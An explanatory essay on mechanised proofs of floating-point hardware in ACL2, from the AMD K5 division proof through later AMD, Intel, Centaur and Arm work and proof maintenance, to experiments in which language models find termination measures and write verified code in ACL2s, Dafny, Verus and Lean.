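Lynch, Kaufmann and Moore first worked out a proof by hand and then turned it into a series of statements for ACL2 to prove. Like any proof written for people, it relied on facts that specialists take for granted. ACL2 had support for fractions but no library about floating-point numbers, so the team had to state and prove what Moore, on his web page *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, calls "floating-point folklore". Typical examples are:

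- Rounding −x toward zero gives the negative of rounding x toward zero.
- If x is at most y, then x rounded is at most y rounded.
- The product of an m-bit number and an n-bit number fits in m + n bits.
- The exponent of a sum is at most one more than the larger of the two exponents.

Nobody would doubt these properties, but ACL2 can't use them until someone has written them down and ACL2 has proved them. Many needed separate versions for different rounding styles. In their 1996 report, Moore and colleagues write that identifying and proving such properties took "a large percentage of the total manpower".

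Some basic facts were hard to prove. One was a lemma the team called Sticky Plus, which concerns adding a number x to a much smaller number y and sticky-rounding the sum. It states that sticky-rounding y first does not change the result, provided the rounding keeps enough bits of y and y's exponent is at least two below that of x. The program depends on this whenever it adds two digits, because it never has room for all the bits. The team found the lemma "singularly difficult to prove", and their proof had to consider the signs and relative sizes of x and y. David Russinoff later found a more elegant proof while verifying the K5's square-root program.

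Another group of lemmas shows that the intermediate results fit in the available bits. The product of a 24-bit quotient digit and a 64-bit divisor can need 88 bits, but the program must store the remainder in 64. The remainder fits because the program subtracts the product from a number so close to it that the leading bits cancel. People had to write a lemma for this cancellation, stating precisely how close the two numbers must be.

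The team worked through the program line by line and bounded the exponent of each result. These bounds could be loose because the registers allow 17 bits for the exponent and the inputs use only 15. By the last line, the bounds allow the quotient's exponent to be anywhere from 535 below to 25 above the difference between the exponents of p and d, although the true exponent can only be that difference or one less.

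ACL2 saved the team work on parts of the proof. For the table of reciprocals, they wrote a short function that tests whether every entry in a table is accurate enough, and proved that any table that passes gives good approximations. ACL2 then ran the function on the K5's 128 entries in about a hundredth of a second. If AMD had changed an entry, the team would not have had to revise the argument as long as the new table passed.

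In other places ACL2 needed more detail than a human reader would. The proof that the reciprocal is accurate covers only values of d from 1 up to 2, because doubling d halves the answer. On paper, this step is one lemma with a six-line proof. For ACL2, the user had already supplied rules for simplifying powers of two, but still had to prove a scaling lemma for each earlier step of the calculation. ACL2 then proved the original lemma automatically in about a fifth of a second, which was possible only because the user had broken the problem into suitable pieces.

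### Separating the quotient digits

A few lemmas required insight. Sticky Plus applies to the quotient digits only if their exponents are far enough apart, so the team had to prove that they are. For the first two digits, q0 and q1, the team proved that unless q1 is zero, its exponent is at least 23 below that of q0, which makes q1 millions of times smaller.

The program computes q1 by multiplying the remainder, p − d × q0, by the approximate reciprocal sd and rounding the result. So it is enough to show that the absolute value of sd × (p − d × q0) is less than 2^(e − 23), where e is the exponent of q0. Two errors make the remainder nonzero. First, the unrounded first digit, t, is slightly wrong because the program computes it from an approximate reciprocal and only the top 32 bits of p. Second, the program rounds t to 24 bits to get q0.

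Bounding each error separately and adding the bounds is not quite enough. The error in t can contribute up to half of the permitted amount and the rounding up to all of it, so together they might exceed the limit by half.

The authors solved this with what they call "perhaps the most surprising move of the proof". They split the remainder into two parts:

```
p − d × q0  =  (p − d × t)  +  d × (t − q0)
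```

In the decimal example t is 35.69 and q0 is 36, so the equation becomes −2 = 1.72 + (−3.72).

The two parts always have opposite signs, or one of them is zero. Suppose p and d are positive. The approximate reciprocal is never above 1/d, and cutting p down to 32 bits never makes it larger, so t is at most p/d and p − d × t is never negative. The program rounds t away from zero to get q0, so t − q0 is never positive. Adding two numbers with opposite signs never gives a result larger in size than the larger of the two, so if each part is within the limit, as it is here, their sum is too.

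This argument depends on details of the design. If the program rounded the first digit toward zero, both errors would be in the same direction and the argument would fail. It also relies on the approximate reciprocal never being too large, so an ordinary lemma establishing only that it is close to 1/d would not have been enough. A user looking at a stuck subgoal in ACL2 would see a complicated inequality and no hint to split the remainder at t.

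Once the digits are known to be well separated, the rest of the main proof is fairly short. The exact quotient is the sum of the first three digits and an exact fourth one, p3/d, where p3 is the remainder after three digits. The program computes only an approximation to that fourth digit, but the approximation and the exact value have the same sign and are both tiny compared with the third digit, so the sum after sticky rounding is the same with either. Applying Sticky Plus repeatedly then shows that the program's final rounding gives the same result as rounding p/d itself.

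### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only finite numbers. It excludes infinities, signed zeros (the standard distinguishes +0 from −0) and NaNs, which are "not a number" codes for results such as 0/0. Moore and colleagues report exhaustive testing instead of proof for these cases.

A less visible gap is that the team did not prove that the function `round`, which describes the K5's hardware rounder, follows the IEEE standard. The theorem uses `round` both to define the correct answer and as the last step of the program. The team treated the rounder as a basic block and assumed its behaviour, as they did with the adder and the multiplier. Proving the rounder correct would have required an independent definition of correct rounding.

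If the team's definition of rounding to nearest had mistakenly rounded toward zero, the theorem would still have been true, because its proof needs only one property of `round`, that sticky-rounding a number to 66 bits first does not change the result. To reassure themselves, the team also proved other facts about the rounder, such as that it leaves a number that already fits unchanged, but a rounder with this mistake would have that property too.

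The 32-line model could also differ from the chip. By 1998 the team had changed the proof script several times, each time because it misdescribed a hardware unit. The changes were slight. For example, the 1996 definition of a normal floating-point number allowed one more exponent value at each end of the range than the IEEE standard does, and the 1998 definition fixed this. After each change Moore had ACL2 replay the whole proof, which took about two hours, and none of the changes exposed a bug in the algorithm. This maintenance was easy because the program itself stayed the same.

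### Where the nine weeks went

Computational Logic began work in June 1995 and finished in mid-August. Brock and colleagues report that the proof was completed nine weeks after the team first saw the microcode, and that only Moore worked on it full time. They count over 1,600 definitions and lemmas, which agrees with the figure of about 1,200 lemmas if the other 400 or so were definitions. If all of these were new, the team wrote about 35 per working day, so most can't have been difficult.

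The papers give no hours for Lynch and Kaufmann and don't break down Moore's time by task. The 1998 paper concludes that the method needs an expert who understands both the application and the prover, and that much of what the expert must supply is detail that people would otherwise consider obvious. It adds that "sometimes the proof of the obvious is difficult." The team that took nine weeks was unusually strong, since it included one of ACL2's inventors, its other main developer and the designer of the algorithm. A typical engineering group would surely have taken longer. Before the project, a respected numerical analyst had told the researchers that floating-point error analysis was too complicated to imagine checking by machine.

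Brock and colleagues do break down the time for another project, in which Bishop Brock spent 31 months on a Motorola signal processor:

| Work | Months |
|---|---|
| "Specification" of the processor | 15 |
| Reusable libraries of lemmas | 6 |
| Proof that a simpler model of the processor is equivalent | 5 |
| Two programs, one month each | 2 |
| Reports and travel | 3 |

The 15 months went into a formal model of the chip and included time that Brock spent learning ACL2 and keeping up with changes to the design, so the figure is weaker evidence that specification is the bottleneck than it first appears. Specifying what a program on the chip should do took far less time, though it was not trivial. Brock needed about two weeks and several false starts to specify one of the two programs, which finds the five largest values in a stream of data. This was half of the time he spent on that program.

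On the K5, modelling took much less work because the program was only 32 lines long and the team assumed that the adder, multiplier and rounder worked. The specification was also short, thanks to the IEEE standard. Finding and proving lemmas was almost certainly the largest task, although the evidence is the lemma count and the authors' recollection rather than a record of hours. It is hard to say how much of that work was steering the prover, because lemmas such as the scaling lemmas were partly mathematics and partly a way to get ACL2 to do the algebra.

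"Specification burden" is therefore a poor description of the K5 project. It fits only if "specification" means everything that people wrote in formal notation, a definition that doesn't distinguish the six-line theorem from the 1,200 lemmas supporting it. Brock and colleagues' account of starting work on a new machine fits better. In their experience, most of the effort goes into building the model and a suitable library of rules, and once those exist, the main task is thinking of the informal proof. Much of the K5 work was start-up work of this kind, since Kaufmann and Moore report that its lemmas became the basis of a floating-point library and that AMD's later proofs built on them.

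## Later industrial proofs and the cost of keeping them working

AMD's later proofs needed more lemmas than its K5 division proof, even though much of the K5 effort was start-up work. K5 division needed about 1,200 lemmas in 1995, three operations on a later processor, the K7, needed 3,000 in 1998, and a single multiplier in 2011 needed 8,500 new theorems and definitions. Some of the other work did shrink, because software took over the modelling of circuits and each project could copy most of its specification from the one before.

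### From the K5's square root to the Athlon

After the division proof, David Russinoff verified the K5's square-root microcode. He reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* (1999) that AMD modified the microcode because of the analysis, to ensure the instruction was correct.

The specification took some thought, even though the IEEE standard treats square roots as briefly as division. ACL2 has fractions but no irrational numbers, so it can't express "the exact square root of 2, rounded". Russinoff restated the requirement using only fractions. If b is the input and w is the chip's result, then for all nonnegative fractions l and h:

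```
if  l² ≤ b ≤ h²   then   round(l) ≤ w ≤ round(h)
```

For example, if b = 2 and we round to three decimal places, w must be 1.414, because the square of 1.4142 is slightly less than 2, the square of 1.4143 is slightly more, and both numbers round to 1.414. Fractions close enough to an irrational root always round to the same value as the root, so this version is equivalent to the standard's. Russinoff had to argue for that equivalence on paper because the standard's version can't be expressed in ACL2.

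AMD's K7 processor, sold as the Athlon, implemented division and square root directly in hardware. The K5 proofs had assumed that the multiplier and the rounder worked, but *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* (Russinoff, 1998) also covers the K7's multiplier. It models the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), the level of detail at which engineers describe a circuit before manufacture. An RTL circuit handles strings of bits, while the specification is about fractions, so the proof needed a new layer of lemmas to connect them. One lemma states that if y is less than 2ⁿ, then the bitwise OR of 2ⁿx and y is their sum. For example, 101000 OR 110 is 101110, which in decimal is 40 + 6 = 46.

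The first proof attempts revealed two design flaws that some 80 million tests had missed. The finished proof had about 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas, in addition to the floating-point library from the K5. Russinoff also used the proof to help with the design, leaving the multiplier's width as an unknown to find the smallest width that would work.

### Translating circuits automatically

The K5 team wrote its model by hand and had to correct it several times. For the K7 operations, Russinoff derived the model from a C program that AMD had used for early testing. Neither model was the circuit description itself. AMD then built a translator that produced the model from the circuit description, and Russinoff (2000) applied it to the Athlon's floating-point adder in *A Case Study in Formal Verification of Register-Transfer Logic with ACL2*. The translator worked because AMD had its own circuit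 language, which was simple enough to define exactly. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes a later version that accepts part of Verilog, a standard circuit language.

Seidel (2011), in *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback*, gives examples of the translation. This line of Verilog sets a one-bit wire:

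```verilog
assign imm1 = in1 | (in2 & in3);
```

The translator turns it into this ACL2 function:

```lisp
(defun imm1 (n)
  (lior (in1 n)
        (land (in2 n) (in3 n) 1)
        1))
```

Here `lior` and `land` are the library's versions of OR and AND, the 1s give the width in bits, and n is the clock cycle. A wire's value depends on other signals in the same cycle. A register stores its value between cycles, so its value in cycle n can depend on signals in cycle n−1. A circuit that feeds results back into itself therefore becomes a set of recursive functions, and proofs about it may need induction on n.

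The translator also simplifies its first, literal output, and ACL2 proves that the two versions agree. Translating the multiplier took about 70 minutes, and the team could repeat it whenever the design changed. The translator removed most of the modelling work and the kind of transcription mistake the K5 team had made, but it also became part of the trusted base.

### What the IEEE standard left open

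The specification of the arithmetic carried over almost unchanged. It decodes the inputs into fractions, multiplies them exactly, rounds the product and encodes the result. Seidel gave it the same structure as the specifications for the K7 and its successor, the K8, so the team could check that it matched them. But Seidel warns that specifying a larger set of x86 functions is still error-prone.

The standard defines what a divider or multiplier should output, but not the conditions under which a particular circuit has to work. Intel's engineers faced this problem when they verified the Pentium 4's divider with a different prover, Forte. According to Kaivola and Kohatsu's *Proof Engineering in the Large*, the equation relating inputs to output followed from the standard, but the theorem also had to assume that the circuit was in a normal operating state and that the rest of the processor followed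 the expected protocol. Working out what those phrases meant took a fair amount of investigation. Specifications of a changing design often existed only in the designers' heads, and Kaivola and Kohatsu warn that anyone who reconstructs one from the circuit may copy the circuit's mistakes into it.

AMD's multiplier had the same problem. It can be busy for up to three cycles, so it works only if a separate scheduler holds back new instructions. The team verified the scheduler with a model checker, a tool that searches automatically through the states a circuit can reach. The designers could not state all the constraints on some submodules precisely, and the team had to find some of them by experiment. Sumners's slides *Formal Verif. At AMD.. then and now.. ACL2 or not* list building and maintaining "precise environments" for blocks of circuitry among the biggest issues. A caller would need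 to know these conditions, so they belong to the specification. Hardware verification therefore required real specification work even where a standard existed, mostly on preconditions.

### Why the lemmas multiplied

AMD's library already had more than 600 functions and theorems when Seidel's project began. The 8,500 new ones filled about 250,000 lines, mostly because AMD had heavily optimised the design.

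For example, the multiplier can multiply two pairs of small numbers at once by placing them side by side in the same array of adders, seven bits apart. The designers added no hardware to stop a carry from the lower product spilling into the upper one, because a carry can't travel that far through only three levels of adders. They were right, but this property of the whole multiplier depends on how its smallest parts are wired, so the parts couldn't be verified separately. The design was almost complete before verification started, so it was hard to justify changing it just to make the proof easier.

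The close study led to at least four improvements to the chip. In one rounding circuit, the designers had allowed for one more bit than could affect a result, so AMD was able to remove a row of adders.

The mathematics of floating-point numbers was more reusable. The University of Texas at Austin's *Books and Papers about ACL2 and Its Applications* quotes Russinoff's description of a theory that he developed and applied at several chip companies over more than two decades. AMD's later projects included a faster kind of division and square root for a processor code-named Steamroller. *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT* (2013) compares the proof of that design with a conventional published paper reporting similar results, and shows that the paper was fatally flawed. So checking routine-looking lemmas caught errors that reviewers had missed.

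### Steps that became automatic

Slobodová and colleagues at Centaur relied on *symbolic simulation* instead of AMD's approach. They thought AMD's approach was the most rigorous in the industry but also needed the most manual work, and they doubted that its proofs would hold up well when designs changed. Centaur's tool, GL, runs a circuit with variables in place of actual bits, so each output becomes a logical formula. Another program then looks for values of the variables that make the circuit's output differ from the specification. If none exist, the theorem is true. Otherwise, the engineer gets a counterexample. Sol Swords proved in ACL2 that GL is sound.

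This method needs very few lemmas when it works. Centaur used it on a unit with about 120 operations on packed integers, such as adding several small numbers at once, and verified all but three of them within a couple of weeks. The engineers report that moving these proofs to a new chip took minimal effort.

Multipliers are much harder for symbolic simulation because the formulas become enormous. Centaur's team had to split each multiplier into stages, prove lemmas about the stages with GL, and combine the lemmas in ACL2. More recently, Manjrekar automated a large part of the multiplier proofs at Arm (*On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books*, 2025).

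A hardware multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. It generates many rows of partial products and then adds them up. To do this quickly, it repeatedly replaces three rows, x, y and z, with two rows, s and c. A bit of s is 1 if an odd number of the three bits above it are 1, and a bit of c is 1 if at least two of them are. The rows then satisfy:

```
s + 2c = x + y + z
```

With x = 101, y = 011 and z = 110 in binary, s is 000 and c is 111. In decimal, that is 0 + 2 × 7 = 5 + 3 + 6.

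The theorem is simple, but a proof has to apply it at every such step in a large circuit. Manjrekar's tool does this automatically, in under a second for the largest multipliers Arm has tried, which multiply two 64-bit numbers. People still have to guide the proof that the original rows add up to the right product.

Arm's method also brought back some hand modelling. As Russinoff (2020) explains in *Formal Verification of Arithmetic RTL*, an engineer writes an intermediate model in a restricted form of C, and a translator turns it into ACL2. A commercial equivalence checker establishes that the model matches the circuit. According to Manjrekar, a more abstract model makes the ACL2 proof easier but the equivalence check harder. The new tool helps with both, because the model can now copy most of the circuit directly.

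Another ACL2 tool, VeSCMul, already proved whole multipliers correct automatically, but Arm could not use it because it doesn't handle the functions in Arm's library. Automation that works in one ACL2 setting may therefore need more work before it helps in another.

Centaur automated almost all of the modelling in its work on microcode. Davis, Slobodova and Swords, in *Microcode Verification*, describe how the team reused specifications of each small operation that engineers had already written to verify the circuits. These specifications served as the model of the machine that runs the microcode. The assembler produced an ACL2 copy of the microcode, and the team derived the decoder from the circuit description, so both stayed up to date as the chip changed. Some parts of the model still had no proof linking them to the hardware.

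A six-instruction routine that fills an area of memory with zeros shows what the user still had to write. The user states as preconditions that the addresses are valid, the counter is positive and there is somewhere to return to. The user then describes the loop's effect on the memory, the counter and the address register, and supplies the counter as the measure. Scratch registers need no description. The user also describes a single pass through the loop, once for the last pass and once for the others. These descriptions are lemmas because callers don't need to read them. ACL2 can often prove short blocks like these without further help. For longer blocks, or those that need more mathematics, the user uses ordinary ACL2 proofs with hints and rules.

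### Maintaining the proofs

Intel's project is the clearest case of maintenance taking more work than the original proof. The Pentium 4's divider supported about twenty variants of its basic operations, and its design sometimes changed several times a week. The proof for the first variant took about 15,000 lines. Kaivola and Kohatsu expected the rest to follow easily, but they had built the details of that variant into most of their theorems. Copying the proof twenty times would have produced 300,000 lines, so they generalised it and covered every variant in 45,000. The project took about two and a half person-years, and they spent more of that time rewriting proofs than writing them.

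Kaivola and Kohatsu blame poor planning for much of this, but they also argue that proofs are harder to maintain than programs. Replacing a definition with an equivalent one leaves a program's behavior unchanged but can break a proof, because the prover's rules depend on how an expression is written. The proofs were still useful later. The engineers found no errors in the original divider, but they found a few subtle ones when they re-ran the proofs on a derivative chip.

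At AMD, Seidel's team needed several days to adapt its proofs to a typical small change. Adapting them to one larger change, which added more circuitry for switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip, took a few months. The specification stayed the same, so all the work went into lemmas and hints. Adapting the proofs to a second processor took much less effort than the original verification.

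ACL2's shared libraries need maintenance too. *Proof Robustness in ACL2* (Smith, 2021) counts over 9,400 files, 90,000 function definitions and 170,000 theorems, and estimates that they took "person centuries" of work. A 2016 count found about 123,000 theorems. If growth continued at that pace, the total would now be somewhat above 200,000. The more recent figures are not theorem counts. ACL2's public repository had 56,703 recorded changes as of August 2026, and Debian, a Linux distribution, counts about 15.6 million lines of Lisp in its package for ACL2 version 8.5, including the prover.

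A proof can break even if nobody touches the program it is about. This can happen when someone adds a rule to a library, renames a function or changes one of ACL2's proof procedures. For example, if someone added the reverse of the rule `append-assoc` to a library used in the list-reversal proof, ACL2 could loop and the proof would fail, though every theorem in it would still be true.

Hints attached to a numbered subgoal, such as "Subgoal 2.3.4", are especially fragile because a small change elsewhere may renumber the subgoals. Smith recommends general rules over hints, and definitions layered so that each proof needs to open only one layer. He also favours small libraries that export very little, since "a change to a library you don't include can't break your proofs". Proofs generated by other programs need stricter precautions, such as switching off all but a few rules and naming the induction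 scheme explicitly. That advice probably also applies to proofs written by language models.

The community's main defence is to re-run the whole collection before merging a change, which takes a few hours even on about 100 processor cores. When a proof breaks soon after a change, the cause is often obvious. Smith, who has worked with ACL2 for twenty years, thinks keeping a proof working is usually easy, but repairing one after years of neglect can be very hard. The work at AMD took months, but there the circuit itself had changed.

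### How much carries over to ordinary software

Arithmetic units were a favourable place to start because they have a public standard that rarely changes, they take a few inputs of fixed size, and an error in a manufactured chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most programs people ask an AI to write have none of these advantages.

The lack of a standard is probably the most serious difference. Even on a chip, Slobodová and colleagues found arithmetic easier to specify than some other parts of the design, because Intel's public manuals describe closely related instructions. A billing system or a scheduling app has no such manual, and its users may disagree about what it should do. Some software is closer to arithmetic in this respect. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US defence research programme, lists compilers, file systems and cryptographic algorithms among the software most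 worth verifying, and argues that most other software doesn't need to be verified.

Symbolic simulation depends on fixed-size inputs. GL can treat two 64-bit numbers as 128 variables, but a list of any length has no fixed number of bits. Proofs about programs that accept such lists usually need induction, and often an idea like the generalisation in the list-reversal proof. The automation at Centaur would therefore help with only parts of an ordinary program.

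Chip companies were willing to pay experts for months of work because errors were so expensive. A company that can repair its website in an afternoon has much less reason to do so. This difference matters less if machines can find lemmas and repair proofs cheaply, but the website company would still lack a standard to prove its code against.

Translators and libraries are easier to reuse, so the work of building them is spread over many programs. A reliable translator for a programming language can serve every program that uses only the features it supports.

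Centaur also built a tool for engineers who knew nothing about formal methods. When designers changed a circuit to make it faster, they wrote a short Verilog wrapper that matched the inputs and outputs of the old and new versions. The tool then proved that the two agreed or produced a counterexample. It handled only changes that did not move logic across the circuit's storage elements. For those changes, the old circuit served as the specification. A programmer who asks a language model to speed up an existing function is in a similar position, although an equivalence proof would preserve any bugs in the old version and would not specify what a new feature should do.

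## Controlled experiments with language models in ACL2 and other provers

Researchers tried to automate the search for ACL2 lemmas long before language models could write proofs. *ACL2(ml)* (Heras and Komendantskaya, 2014) describes a tool that suggests lemmas by analogy with earlier proofs. The tool turns each theorem into a table of numbers that reflects its structure, then groups theorems with similar tables. In one example, a user wants to prove that a fast exponentiation function agrees with a simple one. The tool finds a proved theorem of the same form about multiplication, takes the lemma that ACL2 needed there, and replaces the multiplication functions with their exponentiation counterparts. It also searches for counterexamples and discards any suggestion they disprove.

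In this example, ACL2(ml) produced the lemma the user needed only because somebody had already thought of the corresponding lemma for multiplication. A deep-learning system from 2023, which users could call from within ACL2, recommended steps for completing a proof. General-purpose language models don't need a similar ACL2 proof to copy from, so researchers could test them on problems that require a new idea.

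### Finding measures in ACL2s

Termination proofs are convenient for such a test because the goal is always to show that the function stops on every input, and the creative part is often finding a single expression, the measure that decreases at each recursive call.

An early test used a first-year university course taught in ACL2s. *LLMs Take Logic & Computation*, a set of slides from May 2025, reports that Claude scored 65.5 out of 80 on one exam, Gemini 67.5 and ChatGPT 51. The students averaged 70.5. The models had the course textbook and could revise their answers after seeing the errors the prover reported.

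The models did worse on a homework about measures. For one function, a suitable measure was the number of steps remaining, which depends on whether the gap between two numbers is even or odd. One model proposed a long series of wrong measures. On an easier problem, ChatGPT succeeded on its second attempt, after a counterexample showed that its first measure was not always a natural number. It failed when the testers left out the content of the error message.

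These results went out of date within weeks. Three weeks before the talk, Claude could not solve one of the homework problems. A week before, it could solve the problem with help from error messages, and by the day of the talk it solved it on the first try. The presenters didn't know whether Claude had improved or had somehow drawn on their earlier chats.

Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, ran a more careful experiment, using models that could not change partway through. They collected 42 terminating functions from a university logic course and past competitions for termination-proving software. The termination analysis built into ACL2s succeeded on 65% of the course functions and 63% of the competition functions. The better of the two language models, gpt-oss-120b, solved 70% and 93%, respectively.

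The built-in analysis fails on this function of two natural numbers, shown in ordinary notation instead of Lisp:

```
f(a, b)  =  f(3a, 2b)    if 0 < a < b
            0            otherwise
```

As long as a is positive and less than b, the function triples a, doubles b and calls itself again. Both numbers grow, and the gap between them can grow too. But the ratio b/a falls by a third each time, so a eventually catches up. The ratio itself can't be the measure, because a sequence of positive fractions can go on decreasing forever. The model's measure was equivalent to this:

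```
m(a, b)  =  3b/a, rounded down    if 0 < a < b
            0                     otherwise
```

Starting from a = 2 and b = 10, the values are:

```
a       b       b/a      measure
2       10      5.00     15
6       20      3.33     10
18      40      2.22     6
54      80      1.48     4
162     160     0.99     0
```

The measure shrinks every time the function calls itself with 3a and 2b. If the recursion stops there, the measure drops from at least 3 to 0. Otherwise, the new measure is 3 × 2b / 3a, or 2b/a, rounded down. The old value before rounding was 3b/a, which is larger by b/a. Because a is less than b, that difference is more than 1, and two numbers more than 1 apart can't round down to the same whole number. Without the factor of 3, the measure could stay the same. For a = 10 and b = 19, b/a goes from 1.9 to about 1.27, and both round down to 1.

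This problem was near the limit of what the model could do, and it succeeded in only two of twenty attempts.

### Which feedback helped

Medley and Manolios connected each model to ACL2s in a loop. The model proposes a measure, and ACL2s checks that it is a legal definition and returns the right type of value. If so, ACL2s tries to prove that the measure shrinks at every recursive call. If that proof fails, ACL2s searches for a counterexample, an input on which the measure doesn't shrink. The next prompt contains the counterexample or, if the search finds none, the prover's report on the failed proof. The loop ends when ACL2s accepts a measure, the time limit expires or the model runs out of room for more text.

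More of the errors came from illegal definitions than from failed proofs. The models left parentheses unbalanced and misused built-in functions such as `floor`, which in ACL2 divides one argument by another and rounds down but in many other languages takes only one argument.

Many of the 42 functions are public, so the models might have seen solutions during training. To reduce that risk, Medley and Manolios generated hundreds of new functions by combining old ones. "Stacking" two functions produces one function with a switch that selects which to run. "Racing" them flips the switch at every call, and "fusing" them puts a call to one inside a call to the other. Adding the measures for the two original functions gives a measure for the combination.

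Medley and Manolios then ran nine ablations on the stacked functions, each varying one part of the system. In the simplest version, the model received no feedback and just tried again. Other versions showed it the last measure it had tried, then added the errors in its definitions, and then added the failed proofs and counterexamples. They tried these with and without a history of all earlier attempts. Each problem had a thirty-minute limit.

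Both models did best when the feedback covered every type of error, but only for the latest attempt. Adding the history of earlier attempts made the results worse, as did showing the models the full output that a human user of ACL2s sees. For gpt-oss-120b, the version without any feedback was among the top four, so repeated guessing worked fairly well for that model.

In long sessions on hard functions, gpt-oss-120b also sometimes repeated itself until it reached its token limit. In one case it proposed adding 3121 to a measure, wrote that this had failed, and moved on to 3122, 3123 and 3124.

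Both models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, are well behind the best current models, so other language models may still be able to use a history of their errors. Medley and Manolios chose these open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they fit on a single processor and because other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. In *AlgoVeri*, a comparison of other provers by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), gpt-oss-120b mostly stopped improving after about three rounds of error messages, while Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in one of the provers over fifteen rounds.

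### Splitting a problem into parts

The stacked functions also exposed a weakness in how gpt-oss-120b handles combined problems. Medley and Manolios picked ten hard ones and measured how often the model could solve each of the two original functions alone. If it solved one 80% of the time and the other 50% of the time, a model that split the problem perfectly should solve the combination 40% of the time. On seven of the ten, gpt-oss-120b did no better than this prediction, and often worse. Telling it how the functions had been combined, and how to construct the measure from two simpler ones, made little difference.

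ACL2s's built-in analysis is good at this kind of splitting. It works out which recursive calls can lead to which others, then looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking around every loop. If it can't find one for a loop, it can extract that loop as a small function, or *termination core*. Medley and Manolios gave each core to the model, passed the model's measure back to the analysis as a hint, and repeated this until the whole proof succeeded or the model failed on a core.

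The combination solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone. The two complemented each other, since the analysis alone solved nine problems that the model did not.

The size of the gain partly reflects the choice of problems. Stacking joins two independent loops, and the analysis separates exactly such loops, so it recovers the original functions. In an ordinary program the loops may depend on each other, and the analysis might then leave the model with a core nearly as hard as the whole function. Still, the experiment is good evidence that ACL2s's older automation can make up for a model's weaknesses. It used 786 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which is modest for research of this type.

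### Comparing Dafny, Verus and Lean

Much more research has tested language models on other provers than on ACL2. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code satisfies them. Verus does the same for Rust, a language for fast low-level code. Lean is an interactive prover in which the author normally writes more of the proof.

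Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications in these three languages. In the task, which they call "vericoding", the model receives a specification and has to write both the program and whatever the prover needs to accept it.

One task is to add two numbers given as lists of binary digits, with the lowest digit first. The specification requires the result to be a valid list of binary digits whose value is the sum of the inputs' values. The obvious program works through the digits with a carry that starts at 0. But a proof by induction that assumes a carry of 0 fails, because the carry may be 1 at the next digit. The model needs a more general lemma: for any carry c, the result's value is the sum of the inputs' values and c. The same kind of generalization completed the list-reversal proof in ACL2, so tasks like this do test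 whether a model can find lemmas.

Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task, or ten for tasks in the hardest group, and showed it error messages between attempts. Their headline figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and no single model did nearly as well. The table also includes AlgoVeri, which is harder but fairer.

| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
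|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny because its proofs must deal with machine-level details such as integer overflow, and because Verus is newer and appears less in training data. They think Lean is harder mainly because developers have trained models more on mathematical proofs than on proofs about code.

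Their comparison is not quite fair, because the tasks were not the same for all three languages and language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. Zhao and colleagues had experts write matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, and Dafny still came out well ahead. That doesn't entirely settle the matter, because they admit that keeping the specifications identical made some of them unnatural in Lean.

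The study's most useful finding for ACL2 is that Gemini-3 Flash struggled with different things in each system. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax in the first few rounds and spent the rest on the logic. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors after fifteen rounds. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist and had trouble using real ones.

### Later scores

The low Lean scores are already out of date on many of these tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of 423 Lean vericoding tasks with its reasoning mode off and a procedure close to the original one. It solved 95.0% when it could reason before answering, search Lean's library and make up to fifty calls in one continuous conversation. Of the 62 hardest tasks, which concern arithmetic on very large numbers, it had solved 20 after twenty calls, 42 after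 thirty and 54 after fifty.

In that conversation GPT-5.4 could see all its earlier attempts, a setup that had made the weaker models perform worse in ACL2s. Another system in the same work had a parent agent divide the search among several subagents, and its first version solved only 67.8% of the tasks with the same number of calls. So imposing a structure on the search doesn't always help, and a strong model may do better organising its own work.

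Other recent scores are also close to the maximum. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special proof tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 Lean software-verification tasks. The agent program made a large difference. With the paper's own tool, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved all 100 tasks in one agent program and 70 in another.

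*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs many copies of a language model in parallel. It settled all 77 of AlgoVeri's Lean tasks. This is a big improvement on the 7.8% and 11.7% in the table, but the figures are not directly comparable because EasyProver had to prove or refute a fixed statement, whereas the earlier models also had to write the program.

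Language models still fail on many harder tasks. *AxDafny* (2026) reports success on 92.7% of an older Dafny benchmark, in which the model fills in missing annotations, but on only 28.0% of the hard tasks in a newer benchmark, in which the model must also write the program.

Ganguly and colleagues built a test closer to checking AI-written code in practice. A language model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a translator turned them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. EasyProver had thirty minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 52.7%. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which state a function's preconditions and postconditions. The proofs are hard partly because the translated programs keep Rust's fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to show that no calculation overflows even when the puzzle has nothing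 to do with overflow. Some of the 943 unresolved statements may also be false.

### A direct test of lemma-finding

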